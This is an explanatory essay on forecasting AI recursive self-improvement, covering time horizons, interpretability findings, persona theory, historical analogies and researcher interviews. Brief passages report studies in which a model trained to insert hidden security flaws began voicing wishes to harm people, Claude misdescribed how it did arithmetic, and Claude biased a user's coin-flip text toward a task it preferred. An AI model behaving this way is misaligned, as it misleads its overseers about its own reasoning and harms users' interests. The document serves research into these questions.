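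The time a task takes people also predicts a model's success only on average, and results vary greatly between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 completed about a third every time and failed another third every time. Human time does not explain this split, so the tasks must have differed in some other way that affected whether GPT-5 succeeded.

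Task length may matter much less in other kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), people with relevant job experience judged how well language models did labour-market tasks, and success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The shallow slope may partly explain why this is faster than the seven months that METR first reported for software. In METR's equation, raising the odds of success by a factor of 1.8 doubles the time horizon if the slope, β, is 0.6. If β were 0.1, the same gain would multiply the time horizon by 64.

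### Uneven ability

A system that can do an expert's job often fails at the easy tasks around it, which would not happen if machines had human strengths and weaknesses. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention models with advanced mathematical abilities that wrote that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Developers may correct individual mistakes like these in later models, but the unevenness also appears in practical work.

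*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. Of the tasks that people found hard, 76 per cent were in the category that agents found hardest, but so were 44 per cent of the tasks that people found easy. For example, people can close a moving pop-up window without thinking, but an agent that receives only occasional screenshots cannot do it reliably. In 2025, METR estimated that agents' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks.

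These gaps matter for self-improvement because the slowest parts of the work can hold up the rest. A forecaster who pictures an AI researcher as a very fast human may overlook a simple task that the system cannot do, or assume that it needs years of experience for a task it already does well. Finding out which tasks the system can do requires testing them separately.

### How a model adds two numbers

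Some researchers look for similarities to human thinking in a model's internal processes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, took to produce its answers. They replaced parts of the model with simpler components that people could interpret, then altered parts of the original model to check what depended on them.

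When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ended in exactly 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When asked how it had reached the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method of calculating.

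People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision, so a false explanation doesn't by itself show that a model thinks differently from a person. But it is a reason not to rely on a model's own description when judging how similar the two are. The method can also differ between models. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B does addition with a general-purpose component that represents numbers as positions on circles. For instance, to add 6 to 9 on a circle of ten positions, moving six places forward from 9 leads to 5, the last digit of 15.

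### Signs of a shared workspace

A later study found a closer parallel. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processes can read.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they identified a pattern of internal activity that made the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over a thousand varied prompts to separate a general readiness to use a word from its use in one sentence.

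The researchers call the space formed by small combinations of these patterns the J-space. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect. While it counted, the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word appeared in the instructions or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write down. The J-space has limited capacity, and many parts of the network can read from and write to it.

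The study doesn't show that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. It also doesn't show that the model has the brain's architecture. In the theory, separate processors compete for entry to the workspace, which then broadcasts back to them through loops. The researchers found no clearly separate processors, and the broadcast they observed happens in a single pass through the network. Their method starts from words, mostly single ones, so it could miss other things the model uses in its reasoning.

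Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two say that the findings were still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement made the study more thorough, but other laboratories still need to repeat it.

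Whether a successor would share the likeness also depends on where it comes from. A shared workspace might be useful to any system that has to combine intermediate results, since one part can write a result once and many others can read it. If the J-space exists for this reason, a successor might develop something similar even without learning from people. If the likeness comes from human writing instead, a successor trained differently is less likely to share it. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

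### Characters from the training text

Marks and colleagues argue that human psychology is a useful guide to AI assistants because of how developers train them. A language model first learns to predict text. To predict how a story or an argument on a web forum continues, the model has to represent what the people involved believe and want, so it learns to simulate many kinds of character. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an assistant, which on this view mostly selects and refines one of these characters.

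This explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for, it also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly inserts flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. When the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, this did not happen, because writing such code was then a sign of following instructions.

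Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

The view is harder to test when an assistant behaves in ways no person would. Marks and colleagues attribute most such cases to the limits of the language model, which may be portraying a human-like character badly. They may be right, but if every human-like response supports the view and every strange one counts as a poor portrayal, almost nothing can count against it. Predictions made before the training would test the view more fairly.

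A model can also act on a character's preferences when writing text outside the character's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The assistant would get a task it liked if the coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The version without the second stage of training showed no such preference in most variants of the test. Either the character's traits had spread to the rest of the text or the model had preferences of its own, and Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence shows which.

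### Training by reward

Developers increasingly train language models by rewarding successful results, which could make them less like human thinkers. AlphaZero learned to play games from random moves, so its way of pursuing a win did not come from human characters. A language model starts with such characters and may simply reuse them, but more reward training gives it more opportunity to develop a different way of pursuing success.

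The evidence on how much this happens is mixed. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. In another, small models seemed to acquire a new ability to solve hard chess puzzles. A comparison of models before and after the second stage of training found that less than 1 per cent of the internal features it examined were new. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the character view was not becoming less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they find it plausible that it could become much less useful.

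Models often solve problems by writing out their reasoning in steps that people can read. In 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how much OpenAI's latest flagship could do without writing those steps. It roughly estimates a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were nearly too easy to measure it. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. More reasoning now takes place where nobody can read it directly, but it may still resemble human reasoning. The J-space suggests that some of it involves concepts people have words for.

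### What a successor might not inherit

Suppose a company's model proposes training its successor on much less human text and many more problems that a program generates and scores. The successor solves more of the company's research problems, so the company adopts the method. A forecaster has learned that the present model works well on tasks that take people an hour and becomes careless when it simulates a frustrated character. The forecaster has reason to expect the same model to show these patterns next month. The successor may behave differently, because the training that produced them has changed.

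Recursive self-improvement makes this problem worse than it is for ordinary technology, because the training method is one of the things it improves. A forecast that extends the time horizon over many generations assumes that the time a task takes humans will keep predicting how hard it is for machines, even for tasks longer than any in the present data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the pattern should hold for longer tasks. Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited ability.

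Language models' likeness to human thinkers could also last longer than this example suggests. Training tends to reuse abilities that a network already has, and companies may keep training new models on human text first because it is plentiful. New training data also contains descriptions of earlier AI assistants, which could give later models a character to copy. That character might gradually become less human but still be easy to predict from earlier models.

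If models became less like humans, that alone would not slow recursive self-improvement, which can continue whether or not any model wants to improve. A less human model might be better or worse at research, but the company would have less reason to use human experience to predict which.

### Measuring likeness across generations

Researchers could give each new model the same tasks and track how well the time people need for a task predicts its difficulty for the model. If models are coming to resemble human thinkers more closely, human time should explain more of the variation in difficulty between tasks, and models should have fewer unexpected failures on easy ones. If the resemblance is fading, models should increasingly fail tasks that people find easy while completing ones that people find hard. The tasks have to remain difficult enough for the comparison to work. On GPQA Diamond, a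 set of science questions, METR found that human time stopped predicting success as models approached the top score, which could happen even if the models' way of reasoning had not changed.

To study the inner process, researchers could repeat the addition and workspace studies on successive models. If a growing share of internal features first appeared during reward training, that would suggest that models were moving away from what they had learned from human text. A J-space that explained less and less of their reasoning would suggest the same, although this might also happen because a better model kept ideas in the J-space that the present method cannot detect.

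Researchers could test the character view by asking psychologists to predict how an unusual kind of training will change a model's behaviour, and asking other forecasters to predict the same thing using only the records of earlier models. If the psychologists' advantage shrank from one generation of models to the next, human psychology would be becoming less useful as a guide to how models behave.

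Successive models differ in size, data and training, so even a clear trend would not show which difference caused it. A company could learn more by giving different amounts of reward training to copies of one model that has learned only to predict text. If the copies with the most reward training were the least human-like in their failures and inner processes, forecasts based on human comparisons would become less reliable as companies used more of that training.

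## Analogies from evolution, industry, physics and human learning

A forecaster who doubts that machines will keep resembling people can compare recursive self-improvement with some other process. Writers have compared it with the evolution of the human brain, the growth of economies, a nuclear chain reaction, a person's education and a program that translates itself. Some of these comparisons suggest that improvement would be explosive, and others that it would stall.

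Each analogy gives answers to the same four questions: what improves, how long a generation takes, what return additional effort brings, and where the growth stops.

| Process | What improves | Generation time | Returns to further effort | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the human brain | Brain size and design | About 25 years | Steady or rising for millions of years, on a favourable reading | Perhaps energy and the difficulty of childbirth |
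| World economy | Tools and knowledge | Output doubles in about 15 years | Roughly constant, so growth is exponential | Materials, energy and physical law |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Number of neutrons | From under a ten-thousandth of a second to about a tenth of a second | Set by the design of the pile | Control rods or lack of fuel |
| Human learning | A person's skill or a civilisation's knowledge | Years of schooling | Falling, on an unfavourable reading | The brain and its surroundings |
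| Self-compiling compiler | The compiler's own speed | One compilation | One gain, then none | The methods its programmers wrote |

A forecaster can borrow one value from an analogy without the others. For example, someone who thinks evolution is a good guide to the returns to effort doesn't have to accept a generation of 25 years.

### The evolution of the human brain

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Random mutations altered each generation, and those that helped their carriers have more offspring tended to spread. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that this limits how sophisticated the designer of a human-level intelligence has to be, and the argument applies whether or not the designer thinks like a person. But natural selection relied on a vast number of trials in place of sophistication. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that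 between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans evolved.

Yudkowsky also calculates how slow natural selection is. A mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more offspring has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. At 25 years a generation, one improvement takes about 19,000 years, while a programmer can put together hundreds of new parts in a day. He therefore expects the steps towards intelligence to be easier for engineers than they were for natural selection, although selection has a long head start.

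Yudkowsky's evidence about returns comes from the hominids, the apes from which modern humans descend. He notes that the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain had needed far more selection than the last. He also argues from the brain's energy use, about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking were worth little, later generations should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. An AI that could improve its design and add hardware might benefit in the same way, but Yudkowsky accepts that the fossils reveal very little about how large the returns were.

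One lineage is also a very small sample, and the people studying it are its descendants. If returns had collapsed at *Homo erectus*, nobody would be here to discuss it. Yudkowsky addresses this problem using an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and every lock takes much longer than that on average, the few who succeed will tend to have spent similar times on each lock, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. A nearly impossible step in evolution could likewise look ordinary to the species that got past it. Yudkowsky replies that the last few million years are too short to be such a step, so the distortion should affect much earlier history. That deals with the selection effect, but the evidence is still a single case in which brain size, language, population and evolutionary pressure for intelligence all changed together.

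Language raises a further difficulty, because the knowledge it lets people share may explain more of their advantage over chimpanzees than better brains do. If so, most of that advantage may have come from crossing a threshold that no later species or machine can cross again. Yudkowsky answers that people may be only slightly past this threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another, while AI systems might be able to.

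Natural selection did not get better as brains improved, so the hominid record shows what a process of constant ability achieved. In Yudkowsky's earlier terms, this is weak self-improvement. The record counts against the idea that intelligence soon becomes exponentially harder to improve, but it contains no example of an intelligence redesigning itself.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, divide the comparison into three parts. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They pair three ways in which AI could improve with three processes that made people more capable:

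- "Genetic" improvement changes a system's code, design or hardware, as biological evolution changed the brain.
- "Memetic" improvement produces reusable material such as proofs, software tools and records of reasoning, as human culture does. AlphaZero belongs here, because its design stayed fixed while it trained on games it had played.
- "Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour, which frees resources for further specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with every physics book available.

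Genewein and colleagues also describe how the human and AI sides of these pairs differ. Human genes change slowly, so most recent human progress came from culture and cooperation. Developers can edit an AI system's code quickly, so the AI equivalent of genetic improvement could matter much more. Cooperation may matter less, because today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and specialise only superficially.

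This is more useful than a general comparison with evolution because it separates loops that may run at different speeds. It doesn't give those speeds, however, and Genewein and colleagues describe the dynamics as poorly understood. They think the process might stall if tests of new systems can't keep up, or if each further gain needs rapidly growing resources.

### Economies that share their discoveries

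In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson compared machine intelligence with earlier jumps in the rate of growth. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson dated these jumps to the first animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From this pattern he expected another jump, to a doubling time of a week to a month.

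Hanson usually imagined the workers in this economy as emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. He chose them because economists know a good deal about human workers and nothing about alien ones. This choice means that his argument uses the human mind as its model of the mechanism as well as its source of data.

In this kind of economy, each project contributes only a small part of the progress. A company that discovers a better training method can earn more by selling it to thousands of customers than by keeping it to itself. Companies that fall behind can catch up cheaply by buying or copying what others have found.

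Yudkowsky agreed that countries that lag behind can catch up. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could import knowledge that other countries had already produced. But hominids kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because hominid genes did not pass to chimpanzees. AI projects might resemble the countries or the species, depending on how easily improvements pass from one project to another.

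The speed of progress matters as much as the amount of sharing. Suppose a company's rivals copy each of its discoveries after two months. If capability doubles every six months, the company is about 1.3 times as capable as its rivals. If capability doubles every week, it is about 400 times as capable. With the same amount of sharing, the slower progress produces something like Hanson's world and the faster progress something like Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky accepts that he expects a local explosion mostly because he expects large returns. He also moved some way towards Hanson's view because chess programs improved faster once their developers began sharing code.

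The two men also disagreed about how to forecast. Hanson favoured the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases and ignores its details. Experiments support this for ordinary plans. People predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall last year's date than if they picture this year's trip. Hanson warned that people nearly always find a reason why their own case is an exception.

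Yudkowsky objected that people choose different "similar cases" for AI. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the singularity, chose the steady improvement of computer chips, while Hanson chose economic transitions. Someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view, which predicts a new case from similar past ones, works less well when the new case differs more from the past cases than those cases differ from one another.

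Yudkowsky preferred to model the causes of growth, and borrowed an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, but the relationship shifted in the 1970s when the American central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers came to expect inflation. In the same way, the historical pace of chip improvement reflects human engineers who think at a constant speed. If software a million times faster did their work, Yudkowsky saw no reason why the pace should stay the same. He conceded that a forecaster can't observe quantities such as "difficulty" directly, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

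### A multiplication factor just below and just above 1

A nuclear chain reaction is much simpler than an economy. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one.

If a chain reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation, a k of 0.99 leaves about 366 after 100 generations and none after 1,000. With a k of 1.01, there are about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000. A 2 per cent difference in k therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows on its own.

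A reaction below the threshold can still amplify an outside supply. If a source adds 100 neutrons in every generation, the total settles at 100 ÷ (1 − k), which is 1,000 if k is 0.9 and 10,000 if k is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team saw a similar effect in December 1942, when they built the first nuclear pile in Chicago. Each time they pulled the control rod out a little, the neutron count rose and levelled off, until the last pull took k above 1 and the count kept climbing. If a company's staff are like the outside source, an improvement loop that cannot sustain itself might still make their research ten times as productive.

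The pile also shows how much the speed of growth depends on generation time. According to Yudkowsky, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. At that k, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear almost immediately. The average was so long only because about 0.6 per cent of neutrons come later, from fragments of the split atoms. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

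An AI company also has fast steps, such as rewriting a scaffold, and slow ones, such as training a large model. If the self-improvement loop sustains itself only when it includes new models, the training runs will limit its pace, as delayed neutrons limited the pile's. If scaffold changes alone could sustain it, progress could be far faster.

The analogy is imperfect because a neutron disappears when it splits an atom, whereas a better training routine keeps helping in every later turn of the loop. The loop slows mainly because further improvements become harder to find, an effect the growth models represent separately. A company or a capable AI might also work around an obstacle, while the bricks in a pile cannot work around a control rod. Yudkowsky mentions this difference and says he does not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. Fermi could calculate that the pile would reach the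 threshold between its 56th and 57th layers because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium, but nobody understands AI research well enough to make the equivalent calculation.

### Gifted people and their surroundings

François Chollet thinks human learning is a better guide. He made this argument in a 2017 essay, reproduced in part in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on more than a brain. A person also needs a body, an upbringing, a language and other people's knowledge, and children who grow up without human company never fully acquire human abilities. He expects a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve no more than a clever person does today. He says that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the world's major problems, but they aren't.

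Chollet applies the same reasoning to civilisation, which he considers a self-improving system that has been running for thousands of years. His earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He dismisses measures such as patents per year, which he thinks only reflect how many people work in a field. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

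In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky mainly objects that people vary too little to show what a different kind of mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, and it had no complicated new machinery. He suggests testing any such argument on chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than other chimpanzees, and chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, but neither fact would have ruled out people landing on the Moon.

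Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero. Human Go players learn from stronger players and centuries of recorded games, and no one could rediscover all of that knowledge alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. This disproves the general rule that one system can't outdo what a civilisation has learned, and Yudkowsky asks Chollet to explain why AI research should be an exception. One possible reason is that a finished game of Go can be scored immediately, while a new way of training large models may take months to test. AlphaGo Zero is therefore weaker evidence about AI research than about Go.

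Yudkowsky and Chollet are closer on bottlenecks than they seem. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because experiments would still take time. Chollet could accept this as a bottleneck, but a fiftyfold gain would still be enormous. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady rate, although he blames human institutions for this and points out that the world economy has grown exponentially.

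In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other artefacts. Civilisation has greatly increased its techne while human brains have stayed much the same. Chollet therefore has good grounds for saying that this growth depended on surroundings, but it doesn't follow that changing the brains would make little difference, because civilisation has never been able to try it.

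### A compiler that compiles itself

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang chose an analogy from software. A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into instructions a computer can carry out. A good compiler also rearranges the instructions so the finished program runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own source code, which looks like a simple case of recursive self-improvement.

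Suppose programmers write a new compiler whose translations run twice as fast as the old compiler's.

1. The old compiler translates the new compiler's source code. The result, copy A, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler built it. It needs ten minutes to translate the source code again.
2. Copy A translates the same source code and produces copy B. Copy B runs twice as fast, so it needs only five minutes for the same job.
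3. Copy B translates the source code once more and produces copy C. Copies A and B follow the same rules, so they give the same output, and copy C is identical to copy B. It also needs five minutes.

Every later copy will be the same. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a check. They build it in three stages and confirm that the last two copies match.

The gain stops because copy B does the same work sooner but has no new methods for making programs faster. For further gains, the added speed has to lead to better methods. Suppose the compiler spends an hour searching for faster arrangements of the program it translates, and that trying twice as many makes the finished program take 10 per cent less time. A compiler that has become twice as fast can try twice as many arrangements in that hour. Its next copy takes 10 per cent less time for each one, so it can try 11 per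 cent more. The following copy gains only about 1.6 per cent, and the one after that about 0.2 per cent. Together, these extra gains make the compiler about 13 per cent faster. The gains would keep from shrinking only if each doubling of the search cut the running time by at least half.

A fixed search also runs out of useful arrangements eventually, so the loop must rewrite the source code. To do that, it needs something that can propose new methods and a test that rejects bad ones. AlphaEvolve had both when it sped up part of the code that trains Gemini, the model that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes. Chiang's example therefore describes a loop that improves only its speed, and is less relevant to one that also finds new methods.

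Chiang's essay, reproduced in Symmetrical Data Security's *why computers wont make themselves* (2021), also imagines a human-equivalent AI that works on a single task for a hundred years. At a thousand lines of code a day, it could almost write Windows XP, which supposedly had 45 million lines. Chiang thinks this is impressive but still far from creating something more intelligent than itself. The example measures the AI against a human programmer, and lines of code are a poor measure of the task. Karpathy's agent could edit only one file and still found a better way to train a model. The difficulty lies in knowing which lines to write, and the number an AI could write in a hundred years doesn't show how hard that is.

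### Growth that slows down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) considers what usually happens to fast growth. He is willing to assume that machines could approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He says such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

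He uses world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. Ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once the easily caught ones are gone. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit what faster research can achieve, since a process becomes only ten times faster even if nine-tenths of it takes no time. Chip makers face physical limits too, because transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Even large gains in hardware may not bring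 equal gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because ideas run out whoever is looking for them. But diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out an explosion. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014, which meant that the industry had to increase its research effort by about 7 per cent a year to keep doubling the number of transistors every two years. That doubling amounts to growth of about 41 per cent a year. Dividing 41 by 7 gives a return to research of more than 5, well above the growth models' threshold of 1. Chips did not do their own research, and new ones also needed expensive factories, but the example shows that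 ideas can get harder to find even when returns are high enough for a self-improving loop to speed up.

Thorstad's claim about performance has a similar weakness. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields. He measures chess and Go performance in Elo points, but the same gains would look exponential if he measured the odds of winning.

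Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises Chalmers, who supports the explosion argument by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that a small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Chollet's argument about gifted people reaches the opposite conclusion but has a similar flaw, since it also uses small differences between people to predict the effect of much larger ones.

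Taken together, Thorstad's reasons count more against forecasts of acceleration through many orders of magnitude than against a few years of very rapid progress, such as the tenfold speedup his own example allows.

### A lifetime of learning or a billion years of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, showed in a 2020 draft report how much a forecast can depend on the choice of analogy. She wanted to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. This required an estimate of how much computing the training would take, and she derived several from biology.

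One was the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Another was all the computing done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past. At about 10²⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

The second estimate is 10¹⁷ times the first. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, growing from the first estimate to the second would take about 28 years.

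The lifetime estimate assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a child, whose brain already has a structure that evolution produced, so it uses the human mind as a model of how the machine would learn. The evolution estimate assumes only that developers can search for a design about as well as natural selection did, so it comes closer to an upper limit for any kind of mind. It still depends on a rough guess about how many animals there were and how much computing each of them did.

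Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of 5 per cent and the evolution estimate 10 per cent. She put most of the remaining weight on estimates that combined the size of the brain with evidence about how neural networks learn. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Part of the forecast has since been tested. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is twenty times the unadjusted lifetime figure, but GPT-4 did not transform the economy as the industrial revolution did, so a lifetime's computing was not enough with the methods of the time. This result does little to test the evolution estimate, which is still many orders of magnitude higher, and it doesn't show how much computing better methods would need. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that there is no fixed amount of computing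 at which AI arrives, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount can do.

Forecasters now rely less on biology and more on measurements of AI systems. In 2023 Tom Davidson started from computing requirements like Cotra's and added the feedback from AI helping with AI research. Others extend trends in benchmark scores or in METR's time horizon. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They can't say how much this increases capability, which they think could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

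These methods use records of recent machines instead of the brain, but any forecast that uses a time horizon still measures AI against humans. A trend alone is also not enough to describe the self-improvement loop, because past growth in effective compute came largely from human researchers and rising investment. If AI takes over the researchers' work, Lucas's warning about extrapolating from past trends applies.

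### Choosing between analogies

Analogies can influence readers even when they provide no evidence, so an analogy for recursive self-improvement should share the cause that produces the result. A chain reaction does, since each event helps cause more events of the same kind. Natural selection shares the cycle of variation and testing, but it does not get better at producing designs as its products improve. Evolution can therefore help estimate how hard intelligence is to find, but it is a poor guide to how quickly an improving designer would find more of it.

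Anyone who proposes an analogy should also state the differences and work out how each one changes the forecast. Genewein and colleagues, for example, note that developers can edit an AI's code far faster than genes change, which points to faster progress than in human evolution. Improvements also persist, unlike the neutrons in a chain reaction, which favours the AI loop, but the growing difficulty of research works against it. When the differences point both ways, nobody can estimate a speed from the analogy until someone has measured how large they are.

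Finally, the analogy should lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong. If an improvement loop resembles Chiang's compiler, its gains should soon stop when the model and the available methods stay fixed. Weco's AIDE² experiment already had a fixed model, so the company could run it for much longer than eight days to see whether the research agents kept improving. If the loop resembles a pile below the threshold, progress should level off when a company stops adding staff and computers. Above the threshold, progress should continue to accelerate. Hanson's comparison with trading economies predicts that the leading companies will stay close together as progress speeds up, while Yudkowsky's comparison with hominids predicts that one will pull away.

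Several of these tests would be expensive, and a company in a race has little reason to keep its staff and computers fixed for an experiment. Tracking the gap between companies is easier, since outsiders can record how many months pass before a second company matches each new result. That measure could still mislead if the leading company kept its best models private.

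## Surveys and experiments on how framing changes expectations

An analogy for recursive self-improvement may change people's expectations without giving them any evidence. Researchers can measure this kind of effect by asking randomly chosen groups the same question in different words. When they did this for the date machines will outperform people, the answers differed by decades. The most detailed evidence on automated AI research comes from interviews, which reveal people's reasons but not how much the wording affected their answers.

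### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

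Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, often because it would speed up all the others. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first makes programming faster, then takes over parts of the research, and finally runs whole projects. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data came up in five.

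The researchers mainly disagreed about whether incremental improvements would be enough. Most of those at AI companies thought they would be, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough, although one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Company researchers were confident partly because they had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress fail. Academics recalled decades of broken promises in AI. People on both sides also explained the divide by incentives and by who chooses to work where. Sceptics said companies have to impress investors, while company researchers said believers tend to leave universities to join them. One PhD student said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations may all be accurate, but they don't show who is right about the technology.

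Some interviewees gave reasons that researchers could test. One PhD student argued that nobody can identify a field-changing idea in advance, so a system would have trouble learning to choose such ideas. A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging ideas in areas whose papers they had not trained on. Both comments are about how well a system can judge ideas, and neither requires it to judge them as a person does.

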